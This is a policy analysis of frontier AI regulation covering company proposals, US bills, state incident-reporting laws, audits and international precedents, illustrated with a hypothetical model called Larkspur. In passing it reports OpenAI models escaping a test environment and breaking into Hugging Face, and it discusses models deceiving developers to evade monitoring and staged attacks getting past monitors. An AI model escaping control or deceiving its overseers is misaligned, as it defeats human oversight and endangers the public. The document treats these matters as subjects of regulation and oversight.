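Each of the three company proposals would regulate the proposing company's own products. The proposals agree on several points, including outside testing before release and a focus on a few severe dangers, but disagree mainly about what should happen when a model does badly.

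Suppose testers find that Larkspur gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and its developer disagrees. Amodei's plan would let the government keep Larkspur off the market, while OpenAI's plan would let the developer release it the next day with a public explanation. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might stop a cautious company, but as Khan argues, holding a company liable after a catastrophe doesn't undo the catastrophe. Testing seems too weak for the dangers these plans are meant to address unless the government can also block a release.

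The missed deadline matters almost as much. Suppose five developers each release a major model every seven weeks, or about 37 models a year in total, and each evaluation occupies one team for 30 days. Two teams could finish about 24 evaluations a year, so about 13 models would be released without one. A third team could cover nearly all the rest if releases came at even intervals, but companies often launch models in response to one another, so OpenAI's rule would allow releases without an evaluation when the evaluators were busiest.

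Khan suggests giving the evaluators a limited extension instead of releasing the model automatically. De Mooy's fear of endless review is also reasonable, so a workable compromise might allow one extra month, followed by release unless an official signed a written order to stop it.

### Money, politics and scope

A developer that pays for its own tests has some power over the tester. Hassabis accepts industry funding for the body because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Developers could provide that funding without choosing their testers if the government collected it as a levy and assigned the testers itself. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, or $20 million each if five developers split it equally. The FRONTIER Act's "very large" developers spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the levy would be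 at most about 0.6% of their average yearly AI spending.

Licensed verifiers are more exposed to this pressure because they compete for customers, and a developer may prefer the most lenient one. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, replies that competition encourages better methods and that the government can revoke the licences of unreliable verifiers. Revocation would work for common failures, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a clean record for decades. Officials would therefore need to test the verifiers, for example by giving them models with deliberately hidden dangerous abilities and counting how many they caught.

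Developers can also influence a regulator without paying it. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. The companies employ most of the experts, so tests developed without them would be worse. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final decision to the public body. She also questions whether private evaluators are necessary, since the government could test the models of about five frontier developers itself.

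Another objection is that a government could use a veto to punish companies it dislikes or protect companies it favours. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the veto to the four dangers he names. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already sees the administration's closed meetings as the beginning of a "de facto licensing regime".

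These fears are well founded, but they don't show that having no statutory veto is safer. The government stopped Fable 5 without one, under a law Congress wrote for other purposes. A statute could require evidence, set time limits and let a court review the decision. It would also make a veto easier to use, because companies would have less reason to question its legality. On balance, the June order strengthens the case for a statute, as long as the statute also closes the informal routes.

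No single agency could judge everything a general-purpose model can do, so all four proposals focus on severe dangers and leave most uses to other regulators. Even so, Khan worries that CAISI would have to build several new and scientifically immature functions at once, including evaluation, standards and the certification of private assessors.

The narrow scope of these proposals excludes some large losses, a problem they hardly discuss. In an earlier example, an ordinary flaw in Larkspur caused a $10 billion loss across a thousand firms. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. A bug that made Larkspur misjudge loans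 would involve none of these, so it would not count as a catastrophic risk. The proposals therefore treat AI mainly as a dangerous capability and do little about the systemic risk that comes from many firms depending on one model.

### Do the tests work well enough to justify a veto?

A regulator can't fairly block a model for failing a test that nobody trusts. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

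In the Fable 5 case, the government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious the Amazon technique was. The government considered it serious enough to stop two models, while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work. Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a way around a model's safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scale would be more convincing if officials or independent researchers did the scoring.

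Because the tests are immature, Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary ones and making them binding once they work. His standards body would update them perhaps every three months and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. This approach is sensible for routine approval, but a dangerous model could arrive before the tests are ready, and nobody has said how reliable they must be before they become binding.

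Officials could use an emergency power before a complete set of tests exists. If Larkspur had already helped an attacker shut down a hospital, they could act on that evidence without a general measure of cyber capability. It makes sense to create a narrow emergency power first and add routine approval later, as the measurements improve.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the closest Congress has come to granting the power to stop a model's release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand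 a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

These rules would have answered most of the questions that members of Congress asked about Fable 5. They might not have prevented the shutdown, because it lasted 18 days, which is within the bill's 45 days. But the Secretary would normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The bill also counts help with weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", which would have been hard to show if weaker models could do the same.

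The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A determined administration could probably avoid the limit by giving another reason. The letter to Anthropic, for example, relied on a rule about military intelligence.

Another weakness is the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer in training, so the emergency power wouldn't cover them. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, although developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of capability.

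Other bills divide the power differently:

- **The American AI Security Act**, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. A developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
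- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.
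- **The National AI Charter Act**, a proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal, goes furthest. AI companies would need a federal charter that they renewed every ten years, and Congress itself would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would undergo testing in isolated government facilities before release, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes.

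None of these had become law by the start of December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards before a danger became imminent, a power Fathom had asked for in July.

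The outline would also keep state laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original bill would have overridden them. That may cost Trahan Republican support. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

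Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties. It considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

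## How can regulators monitor AI after the first review?

Both the EU's procedure and the American proposals focus mostly on the weeks around a model's release. Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, would keep changing after that in ways its first review did not cover. Suppose it passes that review in January as a chatbot. In March its developer lets it browse the web and run code, in May a bank lets it send payments, and in July the developer gives it ten times as much computing power to work on each problem.

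The July change is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Suppose Larkspur breaks into a certain kind of computer in 2% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, but an attacker who can pay for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the code for general-purpose AI from the section on the EU, lists new tools, further training, extra computing power and new kinds of use as possible reasons to update a model's safety report. It also lists reasons that don't involve changes to the model, such as a near miss involving a similar model or the development of a better test.

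Monitoring can also find harms too rare for any affordable test to detect. By the calculation in an earlier section, Larkspur could pass a test of three million simulated conversations and still cause serious harm about 100 times a day in wide use. Regulators could learn from those cases what the test couldn't show them, but only if somebody recognises the harm and reports it.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

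A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. If something goes wrong, the developer can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in one evening. The developer can also repair the model while people are using it, for example by adding a filter that applies to every customer at once.

If Larkspur's developer publishes the weights, it gives up this control, and a repair reaches only the users who choose to install it. A regulator could order the developer to take the files down, and the main model-sharing websites would probably cooperate, which would prevent most new downloads. But if 10,000 people already have a copy and 99% of them delete it when asked, the 100 who keep it are probably the people who least ought to have it, and any of them can make more copies.

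A flaw can do much more harm when a model's weights are open. Suppose Larkspur has a flaw that causes $1 million of harm a day and is discovered after 30 days. If the developer can switch the model off at once, the harm stops at $30 million. If downloaded copies stay in use for two years, it reaches $730 million, about 24 times as much. To keep the expected harm equal, reviewers would have to approve dangerous models about 24 times less often when the weights are open, and current tests are far from good enough to make that possible.

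Open weights reduce one kind of systemic risk. If a thousand firms have their own copies of Larkspur, a government order or a failure at the developer's data centre can't make them all lose it at once. Independent researchers can also examine an open model without asking permission, so they may find flaws sooner. Neither benefit helps if the danger is that someone will use the model to make a weapon.

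A hosted model becomes just as hard to recall if thieves copy its weights. A regulator therefore needs to hear about a theft before anyone uses the stolen copy.

### Three state laws and a European code

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same basic template but adds yearly audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

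| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts as an incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
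| Deadline for reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 | No yearly audit, but outside evaluators usually test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
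| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |

None of the three state laws would cover Larkspur at first, because its developer trained it with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. But the laws also count later training. If the developer used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve Larkspur, the total would pass 10²⁶ and the laws would apply. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition. The department will have reason to discuss the threshold, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it.

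The definition of an incident is narrow too. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four.

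The first three kinds all require harm to have happened already. If thieves stole Larkspur's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone, these definitions wouldn't require a report of the theft. Nobody seems to have been physically injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, so whether it would be reportable depends largely on the fourth kind. Lawyers could argue for months over whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe.

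The EU's code sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI (2025) describes a separate deadline for serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

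State penalties are small for companies of this size. If Larkspur's developer has $20 billion in yearly sales, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A company that expected to lose a large customer by reporting an incident would have little financial reason to report it, although hiding it could lead to lawsuits and a scandal. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue face penalties for failing to do so.

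### Before release

The state laws cover internal use of frontier models, a stage that most procedures neglect. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any other schedule, while California lets the developer choose any reasonable one.

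A developer that releases a model every seven weeks could finish one just after sending a quarterly summary and release it before the next summary is due. The laws also let the developer decide how to assess the risk. A state official would learn more from a few standard details, such as how many actions Larkspur takes each day without a person's approval, which of the company's systems it can change, and how often the monitors raise an alarm. The official could then compare summaries between companies and from one quarter to the next.

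New York may be able to ask for such figures without a new law. Its legislature created an office for frontier AI inside the state's financial regulator, let it charge large developers for its costs, and gave it the power to consider further reporting requirements.

### What incident reports can hide

Suppose that in one quarter the developer of Larkspur reports 40 incidents in nine billion customer conversations, and a rival reports 10 in 900 million. The rival looks two and a half times as dangerous per conversation, with 11.1 reported incidents per billion compared with Larkspur's 4.4, even though Larkspur had four times as many in total.

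Suppose also that Larkspur's developer notices and reports only a tenth of its incidents, while the rival reports half. The true numbers would be 400 and 20, or about 44 and 22 per billion conversations, so Larkspur would be twice as dangerous after all. A regulator couldn't discover this from the reported counts alone. If it punished the company with the most reports, it would give every developer a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

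A rise in incident reports is hard to interpret because it could mean that the model has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that the developer has installed better monitors. The state laws don't require developers to report how much people use their models. An incident report under these laws needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Reports under the European Commission's code must contain much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the cause, and any safeguards that failed, but they don't have to include the amount of use either.

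Regulators can estimate how many incidents they are missing if they have two separate sources of reports. California, New York and Illinois all have to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer found 12 of the users' 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also found about 40% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 are missing. Biologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low, though still better than assuming none are missing, if some incidents are so conspicuous that everyone notices them, because the two lists will then overlap more than they would by chance.

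Employees can provide a third source of information. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers, and require large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. New York's law has no such section.

Counting incidents won't help much with the worst harms because there will be so few. A fall from two incidents one year to one the next could easily be luck, but a fall from 200 near misses to 100 would be hard to explain that way. This is a good reason to collect reports of near misses, as aviation has long done and hospitals later tried to do. Under the EU's code, a near miss can be a reason to update the safety report, while the state laws mostly cover only incidents that cause harm.

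### Studies promised after approval

Drug regulators have long experience monitoring products they have already approved. Carpenter and Ezell describe how these regulators inspect factories, collect reports of "adverse events" and monitor other data on a drug's risks. Regulators can also use prescription records to estimate roughly how many people take a drug, which solves part of the counting problem.

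Regulators have had less success in getting companies to finish the studies they promised. The researchers Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg looked at the drugs the FDA approved in 2008 and reported in 2014 that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years after approval. Some of the others may not have been due yet, but a company has much less reason to hurry once it has its approval.

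Five years would be far too long for AI. A developer that released a model every seven weeks would release about 37 in that time, and nobody would still be using the first. If a regulator lets Larkspur onto the market on condition that its developer studies how it behaves in banks, the study should be due within weeks. Permission to sell Larkspur to banks should expire if the study is late, so that the developer loses money by delaying.

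### Who audits the developers?

In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what it has promised. The Illinois law will require an audit every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The law also lets the developer limit what the auditor may copy or take away. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, but may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Illinois General Assembly gave state officials access to the report on request, but apparently with the same kinds of redaction. In the EU, the AI Office normally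 gets the full safety report.

Redactions can remove the most important evidence from a report. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 report on the company covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic may have had good reason to keep that evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

Six companies have also promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Accord is one page long and voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises its four layers:

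1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

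CNA (2026) reported that the White House and the companies set dates for some of this on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls into practice. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. If they use the time to learn how the companies work, this isn't a serious problem. A bigger problem is that their reports go to the board, and Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no requirement for a company to show them to the government or the public. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI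 development.

California is trying to improve AI auditors through two new laws. In autumn 2026 its governor signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). Neither law would help much if developers could still choose what auditors can see.

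### What experts expect, and what a year has shown

There is very little evidence about whether any of these measures work for AI. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures that developers could take would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Reporting incidents and sharing security information did best, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. Outside audits before release got 62% to 87%, and whistleblower protection got 66% to 75%.

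These figures measure opinion and don't show that the measures reduce harm. The survey also asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators supervised it, but these are the conditions most in doubt. Uuk and his co-authors chose the 27 measures partly because they seemed likely to help, so high scores are not very surprising. Only about 8% of the experts, or about six people, worked in industry. The survey is still a reasonable guide to what to try first.

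California has had the longest experience of any state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe its law as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose information about those practices, and gives officials some ability to check. The authors see a dilemma in which acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They conclude that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. (One of the authors has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

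The law's narrow definition of an incident leaves out most of the events that officials could learn from, which is a serious weakness if the law's main purpose is to gather evidence. The public can't yet judge how well the law is working, because the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymous summary isn't due until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

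### When to review again, and when to stop

A regulator should decide in advance which findings require a new review and which require a halt, because in an emergency a company can always argue that the evidence is still unclear. The list below is one reasonable way to sort them.

| What monitoring finds | What should follow |
|---|---|
| A near miss, or a better test than the first review used | A new review within weeks, while the model stays in use |
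| The developer plans to add tools, training or much more computing power per task | New tests before customers get the change |
| Staged attacks get past the monitors much more often than the developer predicted | Tighter limits on what the model may do, then a new review |
| The model has given someone real help with a weapon of mass destruction, or has escaped its developer's control | An immediate halt to the dangerous function, or to the whole model if nobody can separate the two |
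| Thieves have copied the weights | Warnings to governments and likely targets, since a halt affects only the developer's own copies |

A short halt doesn't need much evidence if the possible loss is large. Suppose a thousand firms together gain $1 billion a year from Larkspur. Stopping it for ten days costs them about $27 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than a 1 in 365 chance of a $10 billion loss. This leaves out the damage a sudden withdrawal could do, for example to a hospital that depends on the model, so it is better to switch off one function, such as running code, when that would be enough. The experts in the 2024 survey were less sure about halts than about reporting. Between 51% and 78% agreed that third-party limits that trigger an immediate halt would reduce the risks effectively.

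The developer can always stop its own hosted model, and the European Commission can order a restriction or recall. None of the three state laws lets an official order a halt. A state attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own safety framework, so a company that promised to stop in certain circumstances would break the law if it carried on. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the company can rewrite the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

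Suppose Larkspur is now big enough for the state laws to apply, and its developer tells the Illinois authorities that the model is out of control and could kill someone. The officials can alert the police, other agencies and the federal government. The only tool the federal government has used to stop a model is the export control order of June 2026, whose legal basis is doubtful. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is still a proposal. Unless the developer agrees to stop the model, the officials would probably have to ask a court for an order under some older law, and persuade a judge within hours that the law applied to an AI model.

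## How are harms that cross borders regulated?

If Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, disabled hospitals in Brazil, Brazilian officials could do even less than officials in Illinois. They would have had no say in how its developer tested it. The developer's government could have required better tests, but it might have had little reason to. Suppose stricter testing costs the home country $200 million a year, mostly in lost sales, and prevents an average of $1 billion a year in damage worldwide. If only a tenth of that damage would happen at home, the home country would lose $200 million to save itself $100 million, even though the world would gain a net $800 million.

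One careless country can also undo much of what the others achieve. If developers in each of five countries have a 1% yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total yearly risk is about 4.9%. If four of the countries each cut their chance to 0.1%, the total falls to 1.4%, and the fifth country accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk, which the other four still bear.

### Disease and the duty to report

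The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a warning system for harm of this kind. Under its International Health Regulations, which cover 196 countries, a government that learns of an urgent health event should assess it within 48 hours by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
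- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza. The WHO can also follow up rumours and news reports, and the government concerned has 24 hours to give a first reply.

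The rules apply even when a disease hasn't been identified, which makes them useful for new ones. But the WHO can't enter a country without permission or punish one that fails to report an outbreak. In December 2019 its staff learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local website and other public reports. They asked China about the cases on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published the sequence until 11 January.

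Countries that do report quickly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. Many countries also can't detect outbreaks well enough to report them. In 2014, two years after the original deadline, only 64 countries told the WHO that they had the minimum capacity the rules require.

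Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above its existing international emergency, when a disease threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt society. Each country must now name an authority to carry out the regulations. A new committee helps countries comply but can't penalise them. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

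### Ozone and schedules that can change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. Member governments can then tighten the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't all agree, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most rich and most developing members. The change binds every member about six months after formal notice, without further ratification.

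The Montreal Protocol let governments start with a mild rule and strengthen it as they learned more. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries moved that date to 1996. Developing countries got extra time and a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes.

The treaty also forbids members to trade in these chemicals with countries outside it. A country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

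Countries in the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but independent scientists can check those reports by measuring the air. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

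The Protocol did not pose the dilemma of the stricter test for Larkspur, at least for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted, so an American president could support the treaty on national interest alone.

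### Nuclear material and counting

A country declares all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors compare its records with what they can count, weigh and sample. They leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to notice if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms. If the material is in its most usable form, they aim to notice within a month.

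Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 400 grams of plutonium each. A thief would have to empty 20 of them to get 8 kilograms. After such a theft, inspectors who opened 140 containers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty, so checking about a seventh of the store gives good evidence of whether that much plutonium is missing.

But counting declared material doesn't reveal undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared places. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

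Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that anyone stops it. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international inspections only in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, accept some inspections voluntarily. The nuclear system is therefore a weaker precedent than it may seem for AI inspections that would be mandatory for both countries.

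### Dangerous pathogen research

In 2004, researchers at a laboratory in Beijing caught SARS, and the outbreak infected nine people and killed one. A more contagious virus could have spread around the world after the same mistake. No international body approves risky experiments before they start, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

In the United States, whether a risky experiment is reviewed depends mainly on who funds it. Under a federal policy published in 2024, a scientist first checks whether a planned experiment falls into a risky category. A committee at the scientist's institution then reviews it and helps write a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency decides whether to support the work. Experiments that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic need a further review by the government department.

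The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to pause federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) The order also ended funding for such work in China and other countries of concern. Violators could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy.

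These rules have little effect on a laboratory that pays for its own experiments. American law separately requires laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens to register and accept inspections, but a foreign laboratory that doesn't seek American funding can ignore both sets of requirements. AI developers are in a similar position because most of their money comes from investors and customers.

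### Does AI meet the same conditions?

| | Can outsiders detect it? | How many producers? | Do the main powers want the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreaks | Usually, because people fall ill | An outbreak can start anywhere | Mostly, though reporting can cost a country trade |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes, from air samples | A few large chemical companies | Yes |
| Nuclear material | Mostly, because it is scarce and needs special plants | A few dozen countries | They want to limit other countries' weapons but keep their own |
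| Pathogen experiments | Rarely | Many laboratories | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres yes; copied models and internal use rarely | A small group of developers | They may agree on preventing accidents and terrorism, but not on who should lead |

The criterion AI meets best is having few producers. Few companies develop frontier models, and the most advanced chips depend on machines made only by ASML, a company in the Netherlands. Inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count containers of plutonium.

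Inspectors couldn't count AI models the way they count nuclear material. Stolen plutonium would be missing from its container, but a thief could copy Larkspur's weights and leave the original in place, and one copy is enough to run the model. No equivalent of an air sample would reveal the copy either. Developers can also stop publishing their models. In May 2026 Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, warned lawmakers that several Chinese companies had stopped updating their open models and might be continuing in private, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report.

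Some parts of AI regulation need international agreement much more than others. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine policy areas using four factors that give governments a reason to cooperate:

- **Cross-border externalities**: one country's choices help or harm others.
- **Regulatory arbitrage**: companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest.
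- **Uneven governance capacity**: some governments lack the staff or skills to regulate alone.
- **Interoperability**: national rules work better if they fit together.

They found strong benefits from cooperation in overseeing companies that provide computing power, tracing where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution, and reducing bias.

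All four factors would probably apply to Larkspur's incident reports. Hospitals in Kenya could learn from a failure in Brazil, the developer could move to avoid a strict reporting law, many governments couldn't investigate the failure themselves, and reports in a common format would be easier to compare. By contrast, a country can protect its citizens from a biased recruitment tool largely through its own employment law.

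The framework helps identify what would be worth agreeing on, but not what governments will accept. Joint evaluations score well, but a test of whether AI can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous information that rivals won't share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes several possible bodies, including one to build expert consensus on the risks and another to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The UN has since created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but it has no schedule of limits for governments to tighten.

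*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) warns that a central body may be slow and brittle, and that strict rules make countries less willing to join. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided the choice between strict rules and wide membership by starting with mild rules and tightening them once countries had joined. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) favours strengthening existing institutions, partly because competition between states makes a powerful new one unlikely.

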